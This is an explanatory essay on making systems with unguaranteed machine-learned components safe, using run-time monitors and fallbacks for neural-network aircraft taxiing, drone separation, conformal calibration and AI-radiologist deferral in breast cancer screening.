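# Designing sociotechnical systems around AI whose behaviour cannot be guaranteed

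## Why a learned model cannot be guaranteed, and what a system around it can add

A machine-learned model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree well with a large set of past cases, and the developers then test how well its outputs match new ones. Nobody writes down the rule for distinguishing a pedestrian from a lamp post, or a good loan from a bad one. Hospitals, welfare offices, carmakers and software companies use such models, often for work that hand-written rules do badly.

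The developers of a learned model cannot offer a guarantee, meaning a justified assurance that a stated property holds in every case within stated conditions, not just on average. Although a programmer can prove that a sorting routine will put every list in order, no one can prove that a pedestrian detector will find every pedestrian. The pedestrians it misses tend to be unusual ones.

A model affects people only through other things, such as a brake, a clerk, a letter or a rule about who may appeal. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) treats an AI system as sociotechnical, meaning that it combines technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. Here, a sociotechnical system is the model together with the people, rules, procedures and other technology through which it affects anyone. Engineers have long built dependable machines from undependable parts. It is an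 open question how far this can work when the undependable part is a learned model, and the answer varies considerably between uses.

### No specification to check against

To guarantee a program, an engineer needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program should do for every permitted input. Formal verification then proves mathematically that the code meets it. According to *Safety*, a textbook chapter on building software with learned components, learned models have no meaningful specification of this kind, and it may not even be clear what a correct output would be. This is because developers use learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write. If they could define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, for example, they could use that definition to detect pedestrians without training a model.

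Narrower properties do allow proof. Researchers have paid most attention to robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the output alone:

$$\forall x, x' : \; d(x,x') < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

Here $f$ is the model, $d$ measures how far apart two inputs are, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that counts as small. A tool can check whether a photograph of a stop sign keeps its label for every blurred version within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The check can take as much computing as several thousand ordinary runs of the model, and no useful model passes it for every input, because some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two answers. The formula also doesn't require the label to be correct, so a model that labels a stop sign as a speed limit under every small blur still satisfies it.

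Words such as "safe" and "fair" are also hard to specify because people may not agree on what these words should mean. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish uncertainty about a norm, which better learning might reduce, from cases where the people concerned have never agreed on a norm. More data cannot settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one injury, and different measures of fairness can conflict. Someone has to make these choices, and people with different interests will disagree about them.

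### Averages and clustered errors

Without a specification, developers fall back on testing. A test score is the share of right answers on a sample of cases that the developers kept back from training. But averages enter well before the test, as Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out. The most popular training methods pick the model that minimises something like

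$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

which is the average, over $n$ past cases, of a penalty $\ell$ for the gap between the model's output $f(x_i)$ and the true answer $y_i$. One person in a thousand contributes a thousandth of the weight, so a large error on that person can be a good trade for small gains on the other 999. A high score on such a measure is real evidence about a population. It assures nobody in particular. More testing narrows the gap without closing it: Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, give the impossibility of testing every scenario as the reason for watching models during use.

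A percentage also wrongly suggests that a model's errors are random. Engineers estimating how often steel axles break can reasonably treat the breakages as chance events, because one axle's cracking has little to do with another's. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of the same textbook, warns against reasoning about models in this way, because their errors are tied to particular kinds of input. Its example is a driverless train whose obstacle detector is 99.99% accurate overall but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users.

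Redundancy, the usual engineering remedy for component failure, helps less when failures cluster. Suppose two detectors each miss one obstacle in 100. Together they will miss only one in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but still one in 100 if they learned from the same photographs and miss the same obstacles. *Planning for Mistakes* reports that models with the same training data tend to make similar mistakes, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cautions against multiplying the reliabilities of components without support for their independence. Adding radar to a camera therefore helps more than adding a second camera.

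Averages also hide how serious errors are, which matters most for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or issuing refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that a mean success rate doesn't show whether a failure was a formatting slip or a deleted file, or whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails at random. They ran each task five times on 15 models and found low consistency throughout. An agent that could do a task often failed at it on another attempt, so a single success is weak evidence that the agent will succeed at the same task again.

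### How exceptions arise

An edge case is a situation that is rare or that the designers did not foresee, such as a car approaching a stopped school bus from a side street. An exception is a person or case that a rule or model does not fit, although it works for most. Cen and Raghavan, who propose a right to be an exception, identify four sources of exceptions, only one of which is a shortage of records in the training data. Developers therefore cannot find every exception by counting records.

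Sampling bias can make a learned model fail on rare cases. If only one patient in a dataset has a certain condition, a model that minimises average error may do badly on the next patient who has it. A model can also fail because its capacity is limited, which means it is too simple for the pattern. For example, car prices fall with age and then rise again when cars become vintage. A formula that subtracts a fixed sum for each year of a car's age will suit most cars but undervalue a vintage one.

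Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Cen and Raghavan give the example of an algorithm trained on American criminal justice data and then used in the United Kingdom, where ordinary cases look like exceptions. Their remaining source is partial observability, which means that a relevant fact is missing from the input. For example, a computer science department that admits graduate students purely on their undergraduate subject and grades will reject a history graduate who has since spent five years programming, because on those two measures this applicant is identical to a history graduate who has not.

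The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More data helps with the rare medical condition, and a more flexible formula can price the vintage car. Neither helps with the history graduate, because no model can separate two people whose records are the same. Shift can also begin after launch. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the relation between the inputs and the right answer changes. Under concept drift, every input can look familiar even though the old rule no longer holds.

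Human officials also misjudge unusual people, but Cen and Raghavan argue that a model's exceptions deserve special concern because human errors vary. An applicant whose CV puts off one employer may appeal to the next, but a hiring algorithm that many employers use can pass over the same person again and again.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Statistics offers one guarantee that works with any model, however poor. The method, conformal prediction, replaces a model's single answer with a range or set of answers that has a stated chance of containing the truth. For example, a hospital could use it to predict a range for how many days a patient will stay, and be right 95% of the time.

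1. It sets aside 999 past patients whom the model did not train on.
2. For each one it computes the model's error, the gap in days between the predicted and the actual stay.
3. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 950th, which it calls $q$.
4. For a new patient it reports the model's prediction plus or minus $q$ days.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 999, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that this error is no larger than $q$ is at least 950 in 1,000. In symbols, $P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 0.95$, where $X$ is what the hospital records about the patient, $Y$ is the true stay and $C(X)$ is the reported range. A bad model yields a large $q$ and so a wide range, which is a useful sign of how little to rely on the prediction.

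The 95%, however, is an average over all patients. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the ranges may systematically miss too often in one subgroup while they succeed more often than necessary in another. A group that makes up 2% of the population can fare like this:

| | People | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
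| Everyone else | 9,800 | 9,400 | 400 | 95.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

The method's guarantee holds even though 2% of the people get 20% of the errors. It would still hold if a group of 5% got a wrong answer every time, provided everyone else got a right one.

No method can usefully guarantee 95% coverage for every kind of patient separately without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts proofs from 2012 and 2014 that any method with this guarantee for all possible data must give ranges of infinite expected length. Roughly, the reason is that a precise enough description fits at most one past patient, so the records cannot rule out that the next such patient will be quite different. Researchers have therefore sought weaker guarantees, such as coverage within chosen groups, which *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional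 Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes. A hospital can run the four steps separately for patients over 80, if it has enough of them. A group that nobody thought to name, or that the records do not identify, still gets only the average guarantee. If the patient population changes, the assumption behind the whole calculation no longer holds.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

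In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that engineers habitually confuse reliability with safety, although a system can have either without the other. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses.

Her best-known example of an unsafe system made of reliable parts is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal, which was expected. The software treated the signal as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The craft crashed. No component had failed, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the engine control would interact.

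A system can be safe even if one of its parts is unreliable, which is encouraging for anyone who has to use a learned model. A tank of flammable gas with thicker walls will burst less often, but at a higher pressure and with a worse explosion. A tank with thinner, less reliable walls is safer if it has a valve that releases gas when the pressure rises. Leveson advises identifying the hazard, the state of the system that can lead to an accident, and keeping the system out of it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to apply STPA, her method of hazard analysis, to the most advanced AI models.

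The doors of a driverless train show how this works with a learned component. A camera and a vision model look for passengers in the doorway, and *Planning for Mistakes* assumes that the model will sometimes miss one. A pressure sensor in the door provides a separate check. Leaving aside a manual override by staff, the door can then trap a passenger only if the model misses the person and the sensor fails at the same time. The designers can also make the door stay open by default whenever the sensor's software crashes. Neither measure improves the model. Unlike the model, the pressure sensor has a simple specification that an engineer can test it against.

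This still does not guarantee the safety of the whole train, because assumptions about its surroundings can be wrong and the list of hazards can have gaps. *Safety* explains that engineers therefore usually try to demonstrate an acceptable level of risk, using evidence from field trials and evidence that the design process was careful. This is a weaker claim than proof, but people accept the same kind of claim for medical devices.

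### The means of compensation

The measures that designers can put around a model fall under a handful of names.

- Operating limits are the stated conditions in which people may use the system.
- A monitor is a check, by software or by people during use, that looks for signs that the model is failing or is outside its limits.
- A fallback is what the system does when nobody should trust the model: it stops, uses a simpler rule or hands over to a person.
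- Deferral is the fallback that sends the model's uncertain cases to a person for decision.
- Reversibility means that someone can undo an action after it turns out to be wrong, as with a thermostat setting and unlike a collision.
- Appeal lets the person whom a decision affects have it looked at again, usually by a human reviewer.
- Withdrawal takes the system out of use, a decision that its owners may reach at any time while it is running.

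Operating limits may be the most powerful of these safeguards. In 2016 a Tesla on its "Autopilot" setting drove into a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe concludes that the maker should either ensure that the vision system can detect such a predictable sight or restrict its use to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

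A monitor that could tell directly whether each of a learned model's answers was right would make the model unnecessary. Naveed and colleagues report that the true answers are often unavailable during use, so engineers monitor proxies such as changes in the inputs. The better designs use an independent channel to check the consequences of the model's output. For example, if a learned model controls a train's speed, a gyroscope can detect that the carriage is leaning dangerously in a curve, and a separate controller can then brake without assessing the model's reasoning.

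Which measure helps depends on why the case is an exception. An input monitor has a fair chance of detecting distribution shift, because the new cases look different from the old ones, but it cannot detect a missing fact. The history graduate's application looks normal and the model may well be confident about it, so neither a monitor nor deferral of uncertain cases will pick it out. In an appeal, the applicant can mention the five years of programming. But an appeal comes after the harm has begun, and only from people who know that a decision went against them and have the means to contest it.

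### The case for better models and fewer safeguards

A sceptic can fairly reply that the surest way to reduce failures is to improve the model, because errors it no longer makes don't have to be caught by a monitor or appealed by an applicant. There is good evidence that models are improving in relevant ways. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues of models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the recent leading models broke rules markedly less often, and their stated confidence matched their actual success better. Better calibration also improves deferral.

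The paper's main finding, however, is that over 24 months accuracy rose a great deal and overall reliability only a little. This needs careful reading, because the paper's reliability measures are designed to be independent of accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency score is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A new model can therefore fail far less often than its predecessor and show no gain in consistency. The finding does establish that a rising success rate is little help in predicting which attempts will fail, which an operator needs to know to decide where to put a safeguard.

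Safeguards such as extra sensors also cost money, and people who see too many warnings start to dismiss them unread. Sometimes a safeguard causes the accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Before the last flight of the space shuttle Challenger, the presence of a second sealing ring helped persuade managers that a cold-weather launch was acceptable, but both rings failed.

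The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from cases like these that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and that adding protection makes matters worse by adding complexity. Dulac and colleagues accept much of his diagnosis but reject his conclusion. They object that he considered only duplicate parts, which guard against random breakage and little else. Removing a hazard or loosening the links between parts often makes a system simpler. Their position seems stronger, and it should concern designers of AI systems, because a second model that checks the first is much closer to a duplicate part than to a fence along the track.

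Some AI products cannot be made useful by improving either the model or the system around it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examined 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorted them by cause. The categories included missing safety features and impossible tasks, such as judging character from a face, where no plausible link exists between the data and the thing to be predicted. No reviewer or appeal procedure can make a product built for an impossible task worth having, so the right measure is not to use it.

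Even a good arrangement can decay. Dobbe cites Jens Rasmussen's finding that safety defences tend to degenerate where pressure to cut costs dominates. A good safety record makes cost cuts easier. Leveson writes in *Safety-III* that when no accident happens for a long time, people come to believe that the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed.

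## Aircraft taxiing by neural network, with a monitor that takes over

Around 2020 Boeing had an experimental system that steered an aircraft along a runway or taxiway using a camera. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes such a system on an unmanned aircraft. A camera on the wing films the ground near the nose, and a neural network with more than two million adjustable numbers estimates from each image the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

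The usual rules for airborne software do not suit such a network. Under the main standard, DO-178C, developers must show that software meets its requirements and does nothing else. To check the second part, testers run tests derived from the requirements and look for branches of the code that never ran, since these may contain unintended functions. But a neural network has hardly any branches, so almost every image passes through the same arithmetic. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that tests reach full coverage of a network so easily that coverage does not reveal unintended behaviour.

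Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched a flight simulator for scenarios in which Boeing's network failed, then retrained it on what they found. Retraining removed several failures, but testing of this kind gives no assurance about scenarios the search did not cover.

Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota demonstrated aircraft taxiing by neural network under Assured Autonomy, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA. They treated the network as untrustworthy and built a system to keep the aircraft on the pavement whatever the network did.

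### The Simplex architecture

In this approach, called run-time assurance, trusted software checks an untrusted component during operation and overrides it when necessary. Its basic form is the four-part Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001.

1. An untrusted controller runs the system in normal conditions. On the taxiway this is the network, together with the steering that depends on it.
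2. A trusted backup does something much simpler, such as braking to a halt.
3. A monitor works out how close the system is to breaking a safety requirement. On the taxiway it does so from measurements that do not pass through the network.
4. A switching rule gives command to the backup when the monitor's reading crosses a threshold.

Engineers then have to verify only the backup, the monitor and the rule. They can also replace the network without repeating that work, which is much of the design's commercial appeal. Cofer (2020) writes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the goal of the relevant industry standard, ASTM F3269, is for the American regulator to accept the monitors as sufficient, so that a manufacturer can keep developing the complex part without recertifying the whole vehicle.

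### The safe set and the switching rule

Most of the difficulty is in deciding when the monitor should take over from the neural network. If it waits until the aircraft has left the taxiway, braking can only limit how far the aircraft travels off it.

The safe set contains every state (combination of position, heading and speed) from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. Some states that are within the limits now are outside the safe set. For example, an aircraft 10 cm inside the edge and rolling outwards has not broken a limit yet, but no brake will stop it in time. The monitor must therefore hand over to the backup while the backup can still keep the aircraft inside the safe set.

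Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, turn this into a number that a computer can calculate during operation:

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(t,x)\big),\; h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big) \Big\}$$

The computer simulates the backup for $T$ seconds from the present state $x$, and $\varphi_b(t,x)$ is the predicted state after $t$ seconds. The function $h$ gives the margin to the nearest limit and is negative once the aircraft has crossed it. The function $h_b$ is zero or more if the aircraft would end the simulation somewhere the backup can hold it indefinitely, such as at a standstill on the taxiway. The smallest of these margins is $h_I$, and the aircraft is in the safe set as long as $h_I$ is not negative. If the system always switches to the backup in time, the aircraft never leaves the safe set, whatever the network does, because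 the calculation does not depend on the network.

An example with invented numbers shows how early the monitor must switch to the brakes. Suppose the aircraft is allowed to drift up to 8 m from the centreline. It moves forward at 5 m/s, drifts sideways at up to 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². As it brakes, its sideways speed falls in proportion to its forward speed. The switch takes 0.5 s.

- During the handover the aircraft drifts up to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m.
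- Braking takes 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 s. The sideways speed falls steadily from 1 m/s to zero, averaging 0.5 m/s, which adds 1.25 m.

The aircraft can drift a total of 1.75 m further, so the switch must happen by 6.25 m. If the monitor's position reading can be off by up to 1 m, the aircraft may be at 6.25 m when the reading is 5.25 m, so the switch must happen at a reading of 5.25 m.

The room the aircraft needs depends heavily on its speed. At 2.5 m/s, the same aircraft drifts 0.25 m during the handover and about 0.31 m while braking, so it needs only 0.56 m. Slowing down frees more than a metre of usable taxiway.

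### A deliberately bad network

Cofer's team used this effect. Their system could issue three commands (normal, slow and halt) based on where the aircraft was and where it would stop. At low speed, the network and the monitors have more time to improve their estimates. The team wanted to avoid unnecessary halts because an aircraft standing on a runway blocks others.

By default, the system used satellite positioning to work out the aircraft's distance from the centreline. If that failed or became too inaccurate, it used conventional image processing that detects the painted line by its edges. The last resort was the inertial system, which adds up measured accelerations along with their small errors, so its estimate gets worse with time. In the example above, every extra metre of uncertainty moves the switching point a metre closer to the centreline, and at 6.25 m of uncertainty the aircraft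 would have to stop even when it seemed to be exactly on the line. Software selected the most reliable estimate, and the team generated that software from a formal specification, along with a proof that it was correct.

To make the networks fail, the team trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These were example runs with a known defect, and Cofer gives no rates for missed excursions or needless stops, but the runs show that the protection did not depend on a good network.

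The whole approach depends on a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the model, and Cofer also questions whether engineers can build them. The best argument for using a network, even if satellite positioning and edge detection can locate the centreline, is that steering needs more precision than monitoring. A position with an error of 1 m is a poor basis for following a painted line but good enough for stopping an aircraft within a strip 16 m wide. This argument doesn't apply to every task. Software that could confirm that a camera image contains no pedestrian would probably be about as complex as the pedestrian detector it was checking.

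### When the measurements are wrong

A monitor depends on accurate measurements. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated delivery drones in crowded city airspace, where buildings and deliberate interference can corrupt satellite positions. A learned policy kept the drones apart by telling each one to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The researchers then falsified the positions by up to 60 m, choosing the errors that best hid the danger, and counted how often two drones came within 100 m of each other.

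The paper compared two safeguards. Both first worked out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the faulty readings. One then overrode any action that failed a hand-written safety condition, much as a Simplex switch would, but this gave no measurable improvement. The other fed the worst-case situation to the learned policy and let it respond. Averaged over all levels of interference, this second safeguard cut near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated episode.

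Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the hand-written condition, which considered only distance and closing speed one second ahead. The policy had learned to resolve encounters over many seconds, and the overrides interrupted it. This result weakens the case for letting a simple, trusted rule overrule a learned policy. But the rule in this experiment was weak. It could choose among only three speed changes, and the researchers added it to a policy that had trained without it. The safeguard that worked also relies on the learned policy to respond well, which nobody can guarantee. Zongo and Wei accept that a regulator who wants proof may still prefer the override.

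The successful safeguard also depended on an assumed limit on how inaccurate the position readings could be. When the researchers set this limit too low, near collisions stayed frequent. Even at the best setting, the safeguard raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode when positioning was perfect, because the drones were avoiding dangers that did not exist.

### A safe state within reach

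Stopping usually makes a taxiing aircraft safe, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Singletary and colleagues tested run-time assurance in flight on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. The untrusted controller was a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. The backup was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

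An abrupt switch would have jolted the pilot, so the system blended the two sets of commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,h_I\}}$$

Deep inside the safe set, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full command. The constant $\beta$ determines how close to the boundary the aircraft gets before the backup has a noticeable effect.

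The system completed all 14 test points, with limits on altitude, position and g-force, but the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. In the team's simplified equations, capping the command at the limit guarantees that the aircraft stays within it, but the real aircraft responded with a slight delay and overshot. The equations also treat the aircraft as a single point and ignore wind. A proof about a safe set applies only to such equations, so engineers have to leave a margin for whatever the equations omit.

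Sometimes a safe state exists but the system cannot always reach it. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated a drone that has to cross a busy road to reach its goal and lands if its vision fails. A controller that began to plan a landing only after the failure brought the drone down on the road. Their controller always kept a landing plan ready, so the drone slowed down before the road until the controller found a way to cross with a landing place always in reach. Keeping the fallback available therefore changed how the drone flew even when nothing was wrong. Robotaxis face a similar problem, since they should be able to reach a stable stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, when they cannot continue.

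A person can also serve as the backup. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a warning system for test flights of aircraft whose behaviour is still uncertain. It aims to alert the pilot 0.25 s before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. Under the switching rule, the handover includes the pilot's reaction time, and people take about 0.25 s at best to react to any signal.

### The price of switching early

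Designers can make any monitor safer by lowering its threshold for taking over, but if they lower it too far, the backup is in charge most of the time and the learned model is pointless. The ground-collision system on American fighters, which contains no machine learning, intervenes late instead. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that it acts only after a human pilot would have, which keeps it from disrupting missions. Switching this late requires accurate predictions of how the aircraft will move and where the ground is.

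Overrides cause a different problem if the controller keeps learning during use. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an unmanned aircraft whose controller adjusts itself according to the gap between intended and actual motion. A safety filter overrides commands that would tilt the aircraft too far, and each override widens the gap. Unless the designers correct for this, the controller compensates for the overrides as if they were errors, until its parameters reach their bounds and the aircraft may become less stable. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the danger comes from the interaction between parts that each work as designed.

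All these designs also need a hazard that engineers can write as a formula, which on a taxiway is a distance in metres. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argues that provable safety envelopes, meaning limits within which a system may operate freely, are possible only where the dynamics are fully known. One example is a rule that each automated car keep far enough behind the next to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car obeys such rules, collisions are provably impossible. Stock exchanges, by contrast, halt trading when prices move too far. This rule doesn't rely on a theory of how markets work, so it offers much weaker assurance. Manheim proposes a middle approach in which software detects unusual changes and people adjust the limits at their own pace, but knew of no system that worked this way.

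### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

In Cofer's demonstration, the monitors could measure the aircraft's position without the network. Sinha and colleagues studied the harder case where monitors cannot do this. Their simulated aircraft had a reliable speed reading but relied on a camera and a network to locate the centreline. The network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In runs without safeguards, rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates immediately went wrong, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

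Without a second measurement of position, a monitor can only check whether the images still resemble the training data. Sinha and colleagues did this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so they used the rebuilding error to score how unfamiliar each image was. The score has no natural threshold, so they set one by calibration.

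1. They defined a fault as an estimate that was wrong by more than 7 degrees or 1.3 m, the most that their steering controller could tolerate.
2. They simulated 100 runs in changing weather, with the true position available, and recorded the score at the first fault in each run that had one.
3. They ranked these scores and chose a threshold that nearly all of them exceeded. With 99 recorded faults and a tolerance of 5%, for instance, it would be the fifth-lowest score.
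4. In use, the aircraft brakes to a stop as soon as the score passes the threshold. The controller has already made sure that it can do this without leaving the runway.

By the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction, about 5 faults in 100 will then go unnoticed, provided that new runs resemble the calibration runs. For a tolerance $\delta$ and $n$ recorded faults, the paper proves that

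$$P(\text{missed fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

In 900 further runs, the share of missed faults stayed below this bound at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even when the bound was as low as 5%. With a bound of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that braked would otherwise have failed, while the rest stopped needlessly.

This is a good result for 100 calibration runs, but risks in passenger aviation are expected to be very small, and guaranteeing a smaller risk takes more data. The researchers need at least 20 recorded faults to guarantee that the monitor misses at most one in 20, and would need about a million to guarantee at most one in a million.

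The guarantee also no longer holds if the weather in use differs from the weather during calibration. The paper's general bound has an extra term for this difference, but no one can calculate a tight value for it without further assumptions. Calibrating on rain and snow therefore gives little assurance that the monitor will work when a low sun reflects off wet paint. The score also measures how unfamiliar an image is, not whether the network has misread it. If the network misreads a scene that looks ordinary, the score stays low and the aircraft carries on. Cofer's team gave their own monitor of this kind a smaller role, helping to decide when the network could resume control after the aircraft had temporarily slowed or stopped. The position monitors kept the aircraft on the taxiway.

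### From demonstration to regulation

The Assured Autonomy team then worked on collision avoidance in the air and reported a flight test in 2022. A neural network and a backup planner each generated a route around another aircraft, and run-time software chose between them. The scenarios Cofer lists include one with a deliberately defective network. Boeing's avoidance network was small enough for the researchers to analyse mathematically, and they found that it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. NASA has applied the same principles to drones. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests in which the safety functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot and could trigger a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

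Approval for passenger aircraft is slower. In 2023, Cofer advised starting with networks whose failure would do little harm, or with small ones that take a few numerical inputs. Networks that process images, such as the taxiing network, could not yet meet the requirements for critical functions.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA says AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and asks for robustness testing, performance monitoring, and evidence that a system performs safely within its declared operating conditions.

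*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) lists safety risk mitigation as a part of EASA's framework separate from assurance of the AI itself. Run-time monitors fit most naturally in that part. The framework also requires developers to define the conditions in which the learned component may operate. If a taxiing network was trained only on data from clear mornings, they would have to specify the hours and weather in which it may steer the aircraft.

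## Breast cancer screening that divides the work between AI and radiologists

Breast screening programmes take X-rays, called mammograms, of women without symptoms to find cancers early. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each woman's mammogram and recall her for further tests if they suspect cancer. Only about five or six in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists, who are scarce in many countries, spend most of their reading time on healthy women.

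Satellite positioning could immediately check the taxiing network's answers, but no separate instrument can do this for an AI that reads mammograms. Doctors cannot take a biopsy from every woman, and a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Designers therefore use the AI's own score to decide how much human attention each mammogram gets. In one study, an AI that performed worse than a radiologist still improved the radiologist's results.

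### How deferral works

Suppose an AI gives each mammogram $x$ a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious images. The designers choose a lower threshold $a$ and an upper threshold $b$. The AI classes a mammogram as normal if its score is below $a$ and as suspicious if it is above $b$, and a radiologist decides the rest. If $A$ is the set of mammograms that the AI keeps, two numbers describe the arrangement:

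$$c = P(x \in A), \qquad r = P(\text{AI is wrong} \mid x \in A)$$

The AI handles a share $c$ of the cases and has an error rate $r$ on that share. Moving the thresholds apart sends more mammograms to the radiologist, so $c$ falls. If most of the AI's mistakes are on mammograms with middling scores, $r$ falls as well.

Now suppose the radiologist has an error rate of $h_A$ on the mammograms in $A$ and $h_D$ on the deferred ones. The overall error rates are

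$$\text{radiologist alone: } \; c\,h_A + (1-c)\,h_D \qquad\qquad \text{with deferral: } \; c\,r + (1-c)\,h_D$$

so deferral lowers the error rate by $c\,(h_A - r)$. The AI's performance on the deferred mammograms has dropped out. It can be poor on those and worse than the radiologist overall, and deferral will still help as long as the AI is better than the radiologist on the cases it keeps. This assumes that the radiologist reads the deferred cases as well as before.

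A single error rate is misleading because cancer is so rare. An AI that called every woman healthy would miss every cancer but be wrong about only six women in 1,000. Researchers therefore measure sensitivity, the share of cancers found, separately from specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

### An AI that did worse alone

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested this division of work on past mammograms from the German screening programme. They ran an AI on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites whose data had not been used to train it, and compared its results with the radiologists' original decisions. Used alone, the AI was 2.6 percentage points less sensitive than the average radiologist and 2.0 points less specific.

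The researchers then let the same AI decide only the cases it was confident about. It classed examinations that scored below a lower threshold as normal, and a "safety net" marked those above an upper threshold as suspicious. The radiologist's original decision stood for the rest. The researchers set the thresholds on a separate set of images, so that 97% of the cancers scored above the lower one and 98% of the normal examinations scored below the upper one. Sensitivity was now 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's and specificity 1.0 point higher, while the AI correctly classed 63% of all examinations as normal.

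Moving the lower threshold, with the safety net unchanged, trades the radiologist's workload against missed cancers:

| Cancers meant to score above the lower threshold | Examinations the AI correctly clears | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologist alone | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
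| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |

Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, going from the first row of the table to the fourth would find one or two more cancers, but would also require about 2,900 more readings and produce about 190 more false alarms. The table cannot show whether the extra detections justify the extra readings and false alarms.

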